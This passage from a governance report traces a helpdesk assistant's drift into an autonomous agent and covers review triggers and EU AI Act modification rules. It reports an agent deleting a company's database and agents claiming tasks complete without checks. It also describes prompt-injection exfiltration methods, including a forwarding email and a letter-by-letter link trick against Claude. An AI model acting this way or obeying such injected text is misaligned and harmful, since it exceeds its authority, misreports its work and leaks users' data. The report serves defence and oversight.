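*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that choosing *k* and the alarm level means trading false alarms against slow detection. The right settings depend partly on how many actions the company can count. With a baseline of 10%, chance alone gives the weekly share a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points if the assistant makes 225 repairs a week, and about 4 if it makes 56. If the weeks are independent and the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the settings above would produce a false alarm about once every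 six and a half years at 225 repairs a week, but about once every four months at 56. A small helpdesk may therefore need a higher alarm level or monthly totals.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods often set the alarm level by assuming that the normal pattern is known or simple. Real data may not fit that assumption, and settings that work for one system may fail on another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed a cumulative-sum rule for conversations with one model and applied it unchanged to two others. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one and 1 of 18 with the other. The study tracked changes within conversations, not human oversight, but its results are a good reason for a company to choose its settings from its own records.

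Human oversight seems to decline gradually enough for this method to be useful. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the same code reviews as *Habituation at the Gate* and found that a straight line fitted the rise in approvals better than a series of sudden steps. Four common measures of the reviewers' language, including how varied and how technical their comments were, showed no consistent decline. The helpdesk would therefore learn more from tracking what employees approve than from checking whether their comments still sound thoughtful.

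An alarm is only a reason to investigate. The share of unattended repairs might rise because employees have stopped checking, or because the assistant now handles more of the simple tickets the company always meant to automate.

### Who can see what

No one can calculate all seven signals automatically, because the necessary information is spread among several parties:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they may be unable to see |
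|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Each request to the model and the tool calls it returns | Which requests belong to the same run, and whether a person checks the result later |
| The company running the agent | Potentially everything from the trigger to the effect | Anything it does not log, and much of what happens inside another supplier's agent |
| The owner of the affected system | The change and the account that made it | Why the agent made the change, and whether anyone approved it |

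Anthropic acknowledges that it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. If the helpdesk assistant used Claude through the API, Anthropic might see one request that leads to a ticket search and another that leads to a permission change. It might not be able to tell that the same stranger's email prompted both. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades in its data took place, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

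The published figures are also weakest for the most autonomous systems. Anthropic's study of expertise excludes runs without an interactive user, which it calls "a substantial share of activity". Johnston and colleagues' running times for Codex also exclude non-interactive runs, such as those started by a script. The helpdesk would belong to this poorly measured group from version 7, when emails start the assistant.

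The company running the agent is in the best position to fill the gap, even without access to the model's internal workings. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) addresses this situation by applying cumulative-sum alarms to records of an agent's observable behaviour. The company has to collect those records first. The helpdesk could give each run an identifier when an email arrives or an employee types a question, then attach it to every model request, tool call, approval and hand-off that follows. IMDA recommends storing logs so that nobody can delete the record of a failure, and asking outside suppliers for logs of their agents' tool calls and access history.

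Change 8 would test this arrangement, because the second assistant belongs to another department. If that department logs each script under a new identifier, its records will show a routine request from a trusted program, and the helpdesk's will show a completed subtask. Neither log would connect the script to the email that started the run, so both departments need to keep the original identifier.

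## Setting review triggers and acting on them

The helpdesk team could have an accurate record of version 0, complete logs and a working drift alarm, and the system could still reach version 8 because nobody had to act on them. A review trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a named person to re-examine the whole system when a specified event occurs. Companies can base a trigger on a score, a list of components, a forbidden combination, a date or a demand for evidence. Each would have stopped the helpdesk team at a different point.

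### A limit on a score

A company that rates its systems for autonomy can require a review whenever a rating passes a limit. IMDA describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD does this with five levels of agency, based on what an agent may do, what data it can access and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light check, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at the top get a review by the company's systems architects, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also adding software to enforce its policies while agents run, before it enables the higher levels.

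The helpdesk could use the five attributes that Cihon and colleagues read from a system's code. If the lower level counts as 0, the middle as 1 and the higher as 2, the totals are:

| Version | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

A limit of 3 would have triggered a review at change 5, and a limit of 5 at change 6. No limit would have singled out change 4, because the reset tool adds no points. A limit of 1 would have triggered a review at change 1, which added a search of old tickets. Adding the scores also treats the attributes as interchangeable, so losing the chat display at change 7 counts as much as gaining the first tool. A total is more useful for deciding how thorough a review should be than whether to hold one.

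### Changes that always need a review

Using a list of components to trigger reviews requires no calculation. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a passage on change management for this purpose. IMDA reasoned that small changes can have disproportionately large effects, especially as systems become more complex. When several agents work together, a change to one can affect the work of the others.

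IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance what starts a review, and names four kinds of trigger:

| Kind | IMDA's examples | A helpdesk example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | An updated model or modified tool | The reset tool arrives (change 4) |
| Environmental | A new domain or business context | The finance team starts using account permissions to decide who may approve payments |
| Performance | Unusual behaviour or worse results | Staff have to reverse more of the assistant's repairs |
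| Regulatory | New compliance requirements | A new rule covers automated decisions about staff |

IMDA then sorts changes by risk. Minor changes, such as prompt refinements, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or an adjustment to autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes, which affect high-stakes decisions, may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

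The entry for adjustments to autonomy matters most at the helpdesk. Nobody reviewed change 6 because it was only a setting, but under IMDA's scheme it would get at least a full review. The entry for prompts is riskier, because the team could have achieved much of the effect of change 5 by adding "keep trying until the ticket is resolved" to the prompt and calling it a refinement. Sorting changes by what the system can now do is safer than sorting them by which file somebody edited.

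A workable list for the helpdesk might cover any tool that alters something, any change in who approves an action, anything new that can start the assistant, any hand-off to another agent, and any new model. Under this list, changes 4, 6, 7 and 8 would get a full review and the other four a lighter one. The list works only if the reviewer then examines the whole system, which none of the original reviewers did.

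### The forbidden combination

Some components are dangerous mainly in combination, and a company can forbid the combination outright. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out the best-known version. A system is open to data theft if it meets three conditions at once:

- It has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
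- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

A prompt injection attack exploits all three conditions by hiding instructions in content that the model will read. The model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. In Willison's example, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages, then delete them. This kind of theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

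Suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. They cannot do that for tools that a customer has combined, so the customer has to check for the flaw. Willison distrusts filters said to stop 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it works.

An agent can send data out through channels that are easy to miss. In 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening a message could send data to an attacker. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that its Claude chatbot could visit, but allowed links on pages Claude had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Anthropic has since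 fixed this vulnerability. A reviewer should therefore count links and images, as well as email, as external communication.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the third condition. Meta published it on 31 October 2025, drawing on Willison's conditions and on a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

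- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as altering an account, so the rule addresses damage as well as theft. An agent that needs all three properties without starting afresh must not operate autonomously and needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

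Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and can access its user's private details [AB], so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant reads from and writes to any website [AC], so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent changes production systems [BC], so its developers filter out data from untrusted authors. An agent may also switch pairs during a session. It could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

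Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, included the rule in its February 2026 guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. The guidance presents the rule as a minimum that organisations must always meet, and uses an agent that answers email automatically as an example of a configuration nobody should allow. The AEPD defines actions broadly, to include sending a reply, copying sensitive information to another place inside the organisation, and altering the agent's own long-term memory. Meta's post doesn't specify whether saving a note counts as changing state.

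These details determine which helpdesk change the rule catches:

| How the reviewer reads the rule | First change caught | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's conditions | 7 | Strangers can write to the assistant, and it answers by email |
| Meta's rule, with only direct messages from outsiders as untrustworthy | 7 | A stranger's message can alter an account without approval |
| Meta's rule, with outside text that employees paste in also untrustworthy | 6 | The approval click, which had supplied the supervision, disappears |
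| The AEPD's version, with pasted text also untrustworthy | 2 | The assistant reads private tickets and saves notes unsupervised |

The strictest reading would flag many ordinary assistants with memory. It still has some justification, because a note saved from a supplier's message at version 2 could influence the assistant after change 4 adds the reset tool.

### What the combination rule misses

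Two properties can be enough for harm. Willison (2025) corrected his account of Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, objecting that Meta's diagram marks untrustworthy input plus the ability to change state as safe. Suppose the helpdesk had an assistant that read incoming email and posted outage notices on a public page, without access to private data. A stranger could get it to announce a false outage. Willison conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

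The rule also concerns attackers, but no outsider tricked the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Meta lists mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. Version 6 of the helpdesk assistant complies on the lenient reading, although it could give the wrong employee access to a folder without anyone checking.

Measuring by session creates another gap, because a new session is a fresh start only if nothing carries over, and change 2 inserts old notes into new prompts. After change 8, the assistant that reads the emails writes instructions for the one that holds the powerful tools, so a stranger's request can pass between them. The reviewer should therefore apply the rule to the whole path, even though the team could argue that neither assistant has all three properties on its own. Change 8 doesn't alter the result, because version 7 already has all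 three.

Meta's rule is provisional, and defences have improved. According to Willison, Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% if the attempts are independent, but closer to 4% if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Willison still worries about attacks that look like normal work, such as a software package whose instructions include downloading files before running the tests, when the download itself steals data. The results are also for a coding agent with a check designed for it. The helpdesk has no such check after change 6, so these results are not a reason to relax the rule there.

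### Approvals that expire

An approval can lapse on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's authorisations to a period or a session by default. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, does this with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential, valid only for that run, that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.

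How long a permission lasts deserves as much thought as what it allows. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command lasts indefinitely for that project or command. But CodeBuddy asks for permission again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious.

Suppose the helpdesk team makes one change every six weeks, starting in week 6. A six-month approval lapses in week 26, two weeks after change 4, so the head of IT must review version 4 before the team reaches auto-approval. A one-year approval lapses in week 52, when the assistant has been past the crossing for 28 weeks and open to strangers' emails for 10. If a crossing is equally likely at any time, the next review comes, on average, half an approval period later.

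Unlike the other triggers, an expiry date needs no event to set it off. It can reveal that the supplier has replaced a model, that a finance team has started relying on account permissions, or that staff have stopped reading what they approve. It achieves nothing if the owner can renew just by clicking a button, so the renewal form should show the differences from the approved baseline and require a decision on each.

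### Evidence before more autonomy

With the triggers above, someone notices a change and reviews it. An evidence gate puts the burden on the team, which has to show that the system is ready before giving it more autonomy. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a ladder of this kind for coding agents:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Propose code | None |
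| 1 | Edit files with a person's approval | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unverified work |
| 2 | Hand back work without approval of each step | A check behind each claim that work is finished, or a flag where there is none |
| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A record of the exact files each agent passed on, and a high share of verified claims on test tasks |
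| 4 | Merge and release code unattended, within a policy | A signed record of where each product came from, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

An agent earns a level for one class of task and drops to a lower one if its results get worse, for instance after a model update. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 real sessions with a coding agent to see what evidence for a level would look like. Of 322 tasks that the agent marked as complete after editing code, only 136 (42%) had any independent check between the edit and the claim. They propose a target of at least 95% for level 3. The sessions came from a single developer, and their prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed, so an agent could meet the target even if its tests failed. They list recording the outcomes of checks among the first improvements to make.

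Jarmak adds a rule to the ladder that some actions always need approval, however good the system's record. At the helpdesk, change 4 would have needed only modest evidence, because staff still approved each repair. Change 6 would have failed for permission changes, either because the team had no separate evidence about them or because they were among the actions that always need approval. It might have passed for password resets, after a check that the approved resets had been correct.

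Gradual rollout applies the same idea to the people and systems an agent can affect. IMDA suggests starting with trained users, vetted tools or lower-risk internal systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, only for its own staff. The agents could not connect to external tool servers and worked only on less critical systems. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, tested its defences against simulated attacks and built a controlled way to connect to approved servers. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. The helpdesk could have tried change 7 on emails from staff addresses first. Results from trusted senders would be weak evidence of how the system handles emails from strangers, so the next stage would need its own tests.

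### Which triggers to combine

The five designs would have had these results at the helpdesk:

| Trigger | First helpdesk change caught | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score limit of 3 | 5 | The reset tool adds no points |
| List of components | 4 | The list covers only changes that somebody reports or detects |
| Meta's combination rule | 7, or 6 on a stricter reading | Accidents need no attacker |
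| Six-month expiry | 4, two weeks late | A harmful change can run for months |
| Evidence gates | 4 lightly, then 6 | The evidence may be poor or come from easier conditions |

The list is the best main trigger because it catches change 4 before launch and anyone can apply it. The combination rule works well as a hard stop that a team cannot waive by itself. An expiry date covers changes nobody noticed. A company with only one or two assistants could manage without scores and would need evidence gates only when a team asks to remove an approval.

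### What the model's developer leaves to the company

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks for the models they develop, and the EU's July 2025 code of practice is for general-purpose models. The helpdesk assistant is a system built on such a model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a company builds an agent on another company's model, there are two regulated objects, the model and the system, and the two companies can have different obligations.

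A developer may retest its model when a better scaffold appears, and may test it with strong scaffolds of its own. But the developer cannot know that a helpdesk has switched off an approval click or connected a mailbox. Even the most demanding framework for models would therefore leave the company to catch all eight changes.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives business customers similar advice. It warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. The customer's security team has to determine whom the agent is acting for and whether its tasks stay within bounds.

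The company also has to watch for changes its suppliers make. At the professional services firm PwC Singapore, the team that built a report-drafting agent monitors for model changes and handles updates through normal change management, so users don't have to. The AEPD advises organisations to keep control over when updates go live and to be able to return to the previous version. MSD confines agents embedded in suppliers' products to those products by default, because the suppliers may not have tested them across other systems. If a company cannot delay a supplier's update, it can at least treat the announcement as a trigger for review.

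### Who signs, and on what evidence

The person who approved the baseline should normally sign the review, because that person accepted the original limits. At the helpdesk, this is the head of IT, who also wants shorter queues, so somebody without that interest should sign too, such as the security lead or the owner of the account system. The AEPD recommends a second, independent check for automated processes with a large effect on people's rights. It also lists conditions for an effective human check, including the authority to change the outcome, freedom from pressure, relevant training, enough information, and enough time, which a reviewer who gets the file an hour before launch does not have.

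The data protection officer and the security team should review the same version together. When they worked separately, neither considered a stranger who could make the assistant both reveal data and change accounts. They need five kinds of evidence:

1. A list of every difference from the approved baseline, including settings and changes in how other departments use the affected systems.
2. A map of the paths from outside text to effects, with the approval steps marked.
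3. Tests of the assembled system, including attempts at actions it should refuse.
4. Records from use, such as rejected proposals, reversed repairs and near misses.
5. Proof that someone can switch the system off and that the work can continue without it.

Testing whether an agent refuses forbidden requests can be fairly simple. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited for data leaks. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights and covered four business areas. They approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages, then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The helpdesk could test access to its staff directory the same way, using an outsider's email address as one of the accounts.

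The software also has to enforce the reviewers' decision. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the system carries on, from an effective gate, which controls whether the system can proceed. The helpdesk can test its gate by rejecting a harmless change and checking that the team cannot deploy it.

### Cutting back, suspending, rolling back or approving

While the reviewers work, somebody has to decide whether to keep the system running. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may justify halting the agent until a person reviews it, and a catastrophic failure may call for shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. At the helpdesk, the review of an extra manual could wait a month, but an open path from a stranger's email to an account should be closed the same day.

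The reviewers then have four main options:

| Decision | When it fits | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cut authority back | One tool or setting causes most of the risk | Other routes to the same effect may remain |
| Suspend | The risk is serious and the facts are unclear | The work still has to be done somehow |
| Roll back | An earlier approved version did the job acceptably | The effects of the later version remain |
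| Approve openly | The benefits justify the new powers, and the controls work | The old record, purpose and notices are out of date |

Suspending a system gets harder the longer a company relies on it. IMDA warns that staff may lose the skills to do a process by hand, which leaves an organisation exposed when its agents fail. If nobody at the helpdesk has reset a password manually for a year, managers will hesitate to switch the assistant off even when they should. Occasional practice keeps staff able to do the work by hand, so managers can still suspend the assistant.

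Rolling back also doesn't undo everything. Reinstalling version 6 would stop strangers' emails from starting the assistant, but anyone who had already gained access to a folder would keep that access. The assistant's memory could still contain notes from those emails. The team would have to check every account changed since change 7, undo the wrong changes and delete the affected notes.

A review can legitimately end with openly approving the system as an agent. Dayos judged 60% of its tickets safe to automate completely, and only 10% too risky for its agent to handle. If the head of IT wants an agent, they should say so openly. The new approval should state the new purpose and limits and set an expiry date. IMDA also recommends telling users what an agent may do and whom to contact when it goes wrong. The helpdesk should therefore stop calling the assistant a question-answering aid.

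A review of version 8 would probably combine several of these decisions. The head of IT could approve automatic password resets for employees who have logged in, restore the click for permission changes, and suspend the scripts until someone has tested them. A person could screen outside emails and pass on the genuine ones. Stability Solutions, a software company in IMDA's collection of cases, had its staff vet outsiders' messages before they reached its first public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this step as the agent improves, and dropping it would be a reason for another review.

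### False alarms and approval fatigue

Every trigger takes reviewers' time. Suppose a company makes 210 changes a year to its assistants, and 10 of them turn an assistant into an autonomous agent. A broad trigger that catches nine of those 10 and flags 20% of the harmless changes produces 49 reviews, 40 of them false alarms. A narrower trigger that catches eight and flags 5% of the harmless changes produces 18 reviews, 10 of them false alarms. The broad trigger catches one more agent but requires 31 more reviews. That may be worthwhile if a missed agent could expose the whole company's files, but not if the extra work leads reviewers to skim all 49.

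Software teams have already run into this limit. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report on more than 10,000 developers that associated AI adoption with 98% more completed code changes and a 91% increase in the time spent reviewing them. These figures are a correlation from an industry source, but a company that speeds up its changes without adding reviewers should still expect a backlog, which can tempt reviewers to approve changes without reading them.

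A company can reduce the burden of approving individual actions without giving up reviews of the system. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can see what it is doing and step in when it matters. Its experiment supports the case against relying on approvals, since paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Willison reports that Anthropic's automated check would have blocked 89% of those commands. He agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that the remaining 11% would get through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

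Intervening after a permission change may be too late, because a stranger can copy a folder's contents within minutes. For the helpdesk, Anthropic's argument therefore supports dropping the approval click for password resets and keeping it for permission changes. An automated check might well be better than a reflexive click for both. Switching from a person to software would still need review, because it changes who decides.

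IMDA also considers it impractical at scale for people to oversee every workflow continuously, and recommends reserving approvals for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. It advises keeping each approval request short and clear about the risk, and asking for a written reason before a person decides on a high-risk action. The system should refuse by default if no supervisor is reachable or an agent attempts an action that no approval policy covers. At the helpdesk, some permission changes would then wait until morning. The team made change 6 to avoid that delay, so the head of IT would have to defend the wait to staff or pay for someone to be on call at night.

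## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

A company sets its own review triggers, but the EU AI Act adds a legal one. Certain changes to a high-risk system, which the Act calls substantial modifications, make it count as a new system that needs a new assessment. Whether the helpdesk assistant needs one depends more on what the company uses it for than on how autonomous it has become.

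### The test, step by step

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service, while a deployer uses it. A company that builds a system for its own staff can be both.

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Some are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under existing EU law. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Before launching a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

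CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains how the definition in Article 3(23) works. A reviewer can apply it in four steps:

1. Check whether the system is high-risk. If it isn't, no new assessment follows.
2. Check whether the change came after the provider placed the system on the market or put it into service.
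3. Check whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment. If so, the change is not a substantial modification.
4. Check whether the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed. Either effect is enough.

Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if the same organisation keeps using it. The provider may not have to repeat every test. CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product law, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect.

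The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of relevant changes. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, whereas the definition covers only changes that do. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties, so a provider has some room to argue that a doubtful change doesn't count.

For employment and most other Annex III purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The same company therefore decides whether its change was substantial and whether the changed system passes. Authorities can demand the documents later, but nobody outside the company has to see them beforehand.

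### Changes planned in the first assessment

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after launch is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. For example, a provider might state that the system will adjust to new data every month and that its accuracy will stay within certain limits. CERRE notes that changes beyond the limits of the original risk assessment could still create new risks.

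*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses this exemption as the basis of a design for agents that rewrite parts of their own scaffold. The model stays fixed, the agent can choose only from a defined set of edits, and each edit must pass a fixed test. The provider could describe the edits and the test before launch. In a simulation of compliance checks for lending, the test admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none increased errors on past cases held back for checking. A weaker test that checked only recent visible errors admitted 550 edits, of which 309 were harmful.

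The simulation used simple programs in place of language models, and no supervisor has reviewed the legal argument. The design also offers no protection if a supplier replaces the underlying model.

A provider that plans a change must still show that the result complies. If this test applied to the helpdesk's changes, the team would gain little by listing all eight in the first assessment and testing only version 0. It would need evidence for every combination it wanted permission to run.

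### Becoming the provider of someone else's system

Under Article 25, a company that buys a system takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last route requires no technical change to the purchased system. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system works as before. It is less clear whether the company becomes one if its human resources staff rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' experience.

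The new provider may struggle to get the evidence it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for recruitment systems built on other companies' models. The recruitment system's provider is responsible for final compliance, but the model's supplier holds some of the technical information the provider needs. A company should therefore ask for that information before it changes the system's purpose.

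### When the duties begin

In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the purposes in Annex III, which include credit scoring and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Akhtyamov correctly gives the December date for credit scoring.

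Providers are still waiting for most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the quality management standard as published and the rest as in development.

The Act applies to high-risk systems that companies put into service before the relevant date only if those systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A company relying on this exemption needs a record of the design as it stood on the relevant date, or it will have trouble showing that later changes were minor.

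The Omnibus also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technology codes for organisations applying to carry out assessments. It does not make agents a high-risk category. The Act has no legal definition of an agent, as Nannini and colleagues observed before the amendment. A change that turns a system into an agent is not, for that reason alone, a substantial modification.

### Two versions of the helpdesk assistant

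Suppose the helpdesk company is in the EU and the December 2027 date has passed. The ordinary assistant answers questions and repairs accounts, and neither is a purpose in Annex III, so it never has a conformity assessment and none of the eight changes can trigger a new one. Nannini and colleagues link customer-service agents, which do similar work, mainly to the Act's transparency rules and to data protection law. Those duties do not require anyone to reapprove version 8.

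Suppose the human resources department asks version 3 of the assistant, which can read tickets and the staff directory but cannot change anything, to rank employees for promotion. The department assumes that people who need less technical help are more capable. CERRE treats evaluating employees for promotion as a high-risk use, so the company must complete a conformity assessment before using the assistant this way. If the company had bought the assistant from a supplier, the change of purpose would make the company the provider.

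So the Act imposes heavier duties on version 3, which still only reads and answers, than on version 8, which changes permissions and runs scripts with no employee involved. This is reasonable because somebody could lose a promotion over a bad ranking, and the Act is meant to protect people's rights as well as their safety. But a company cannot use a system's legal category to measure its autonomy.

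Suppose the company assesses version 3 for this purpose, with a manager making each promotion decision. CERRE discusses several changes to a hiring tool, and similar changes to the ranking assistant would probably have these results:

| Later change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It also ranks outside applicants | Substantial | Recruitment is a separate high-risk purpose |
| It also analyses employees' video interviews | Probably substantial | The assessment did not cover this function or data |
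| Promotions take effect without a manager's decision | Probably substantial | The change affects human oversight |
| Human resources lowers the score needed for the shortlist | Unclear | The code stays the same, but the risk may shift |
| The supplier replaces the model | Depends on the plan and test results | Accuracy may change |
| The company retrains it on a more recent year of tickets | Often routine if planned | Results may shift between groups of employees |

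Auto-approval of password resets would be harder to classify. It would greatly increase what the assistant can do alone, but would have no obvious effect on how it ranks people. The company would have to consider whether the reset tool had weakened the system's security or human oversight. A large increase in autonomy might therefore not clearly meet the test, even for a high-risk system.

CERRE recommends official guidance with examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It suggests covering new tools, agent scaffolding, revised prompts and changes to human oversight, which would include most of the helpdesk's changes. When CERRE published its report in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

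### How gradual change escapes the test

The ordinary helpdesk isn't treated as a new system because the Act gives it no assessed baseline. A general-purpose assistant also lacks a baseline, and it can drift towards a high-risk use without anyone choosing that use. CERRE considers an assistant that gains tools and planning abilities, then independently does work that contributes to a high-risk purpose. At the helpdesk, version 8 might begin deciding whose tickets to handle first by judging employees' past behaviour. Article 25 depends on somebody having modified the intended purpose, and nobody would have done so in this case.

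Draft guidelines from the European Commission may narrow this gap. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened them for consultation on 19 May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft applies to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose. This would help with a system whose parts look harmless separately, but it would not apply to an agent whose actions serve no high-risk purpose.

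Gradual change can also escape being treated as a new system when no single step appears to affect compliance. But Article 3(23) refers to the initial assessment, which gives the provider a fixed point of comparison. If the provider has declared a minimum accuracy, an update that takes the system below it affects compliance, however small the update is.

Human oversight is harder to measure. A manager who decides on promotions might start by reading each employee's full file, later read only a summary, and eventually read only the cases that the assistant flags. Each step might look acceptable compared with the previous one, but the last leaves most employees without human review. The definition refers to "a change" and does not specify how to treat a series of them. The more sensible reading is to compare the whole series with the assessed system, because otherwise a provider could avoid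 a new assessment by splitting one large change into small ones.

Even that comparison can miss effects that pass from one system to another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk, a second uses that score to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The provider of the risk system makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested with, so it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. The risk to patients has changed even though none of the systems has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

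A broad purpose creates a different gap. If the company described the ranking assistant's purpose as "supporting managers and staff", hardly any later use would modify it. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A broader assessment requires more evidence, because the provider must show that the system complies across everything the assessment covers. But where the provider assesses its own system, no outsider tests before launch whether the evidence covers the whole purpose.

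Precise wording helps here, as it does in the company's own approval record. An example is "summarises closed tickets for a manager and does not score or rank people".

### Whether a system can change without an update

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour changes while it runs. Choosing among documented tools or retrieving documents is not a substantial modification if the provider tested and documented that behaviour. Updating the model from data gathered in use may be a substantial modification if the assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is drift, in which an agent finds new ways to combine its tools or accumulates memories that gradually alter what it does.

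EU product law treats a modification as a single event, so it is hard to apply to gradual drift. The Blue Guide's test for software applies when an update changes a product's function or risk and someone then makes the modified product available. If the ranking assistant's saved notes slowly changed its rankings, the company could not say when the modification happened, and it would not have released anything new.

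Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that providers should treat run-time state as versioned architecture. The provider would save the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals so that someone can replay earlier behaviour. It would also compare current behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds for reassessment, and document how it decides whether a change is substantial.

Suppose the assistant ranks an employee third in March and ninth in June from the same file. If the company saved the assistant's March state, it can run the file several times with its March notes and several times with its June notes, holding everything else constant. If the March notes usually produce a rank near third and the June notes a rank near ninth, the notes are the likely cause. If both produce widely scattered ranks, the difference may be due to chance. Without the saved state, the company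 cannot tell whether the notes caused the change. Saved states would contain personal data, so the company would also need rules on who may see them and when to delete them.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot lawfully place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market, because they cannot show continued compliance. This is a legal argument, not a ruling by a court or regulator. It dates from April 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so for Annex III systems it will matter in practice mainly from December 2027.

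Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, is more confident that the Act already contains a workable idea of when an updated system remains the same. Ferrario draws on a philosophical account of how artefacts keep their identity as people alter them. On this account, an AI system persists if three things stay the same:

- Its function, meaning what its designers intend it to do.
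- Its trustworthiness profile, meaning the commitments that define proper functioning, such as accuracy, fairness and human oversight.
- Its trustworthiness level, meaning how well it meets those commitments overall.

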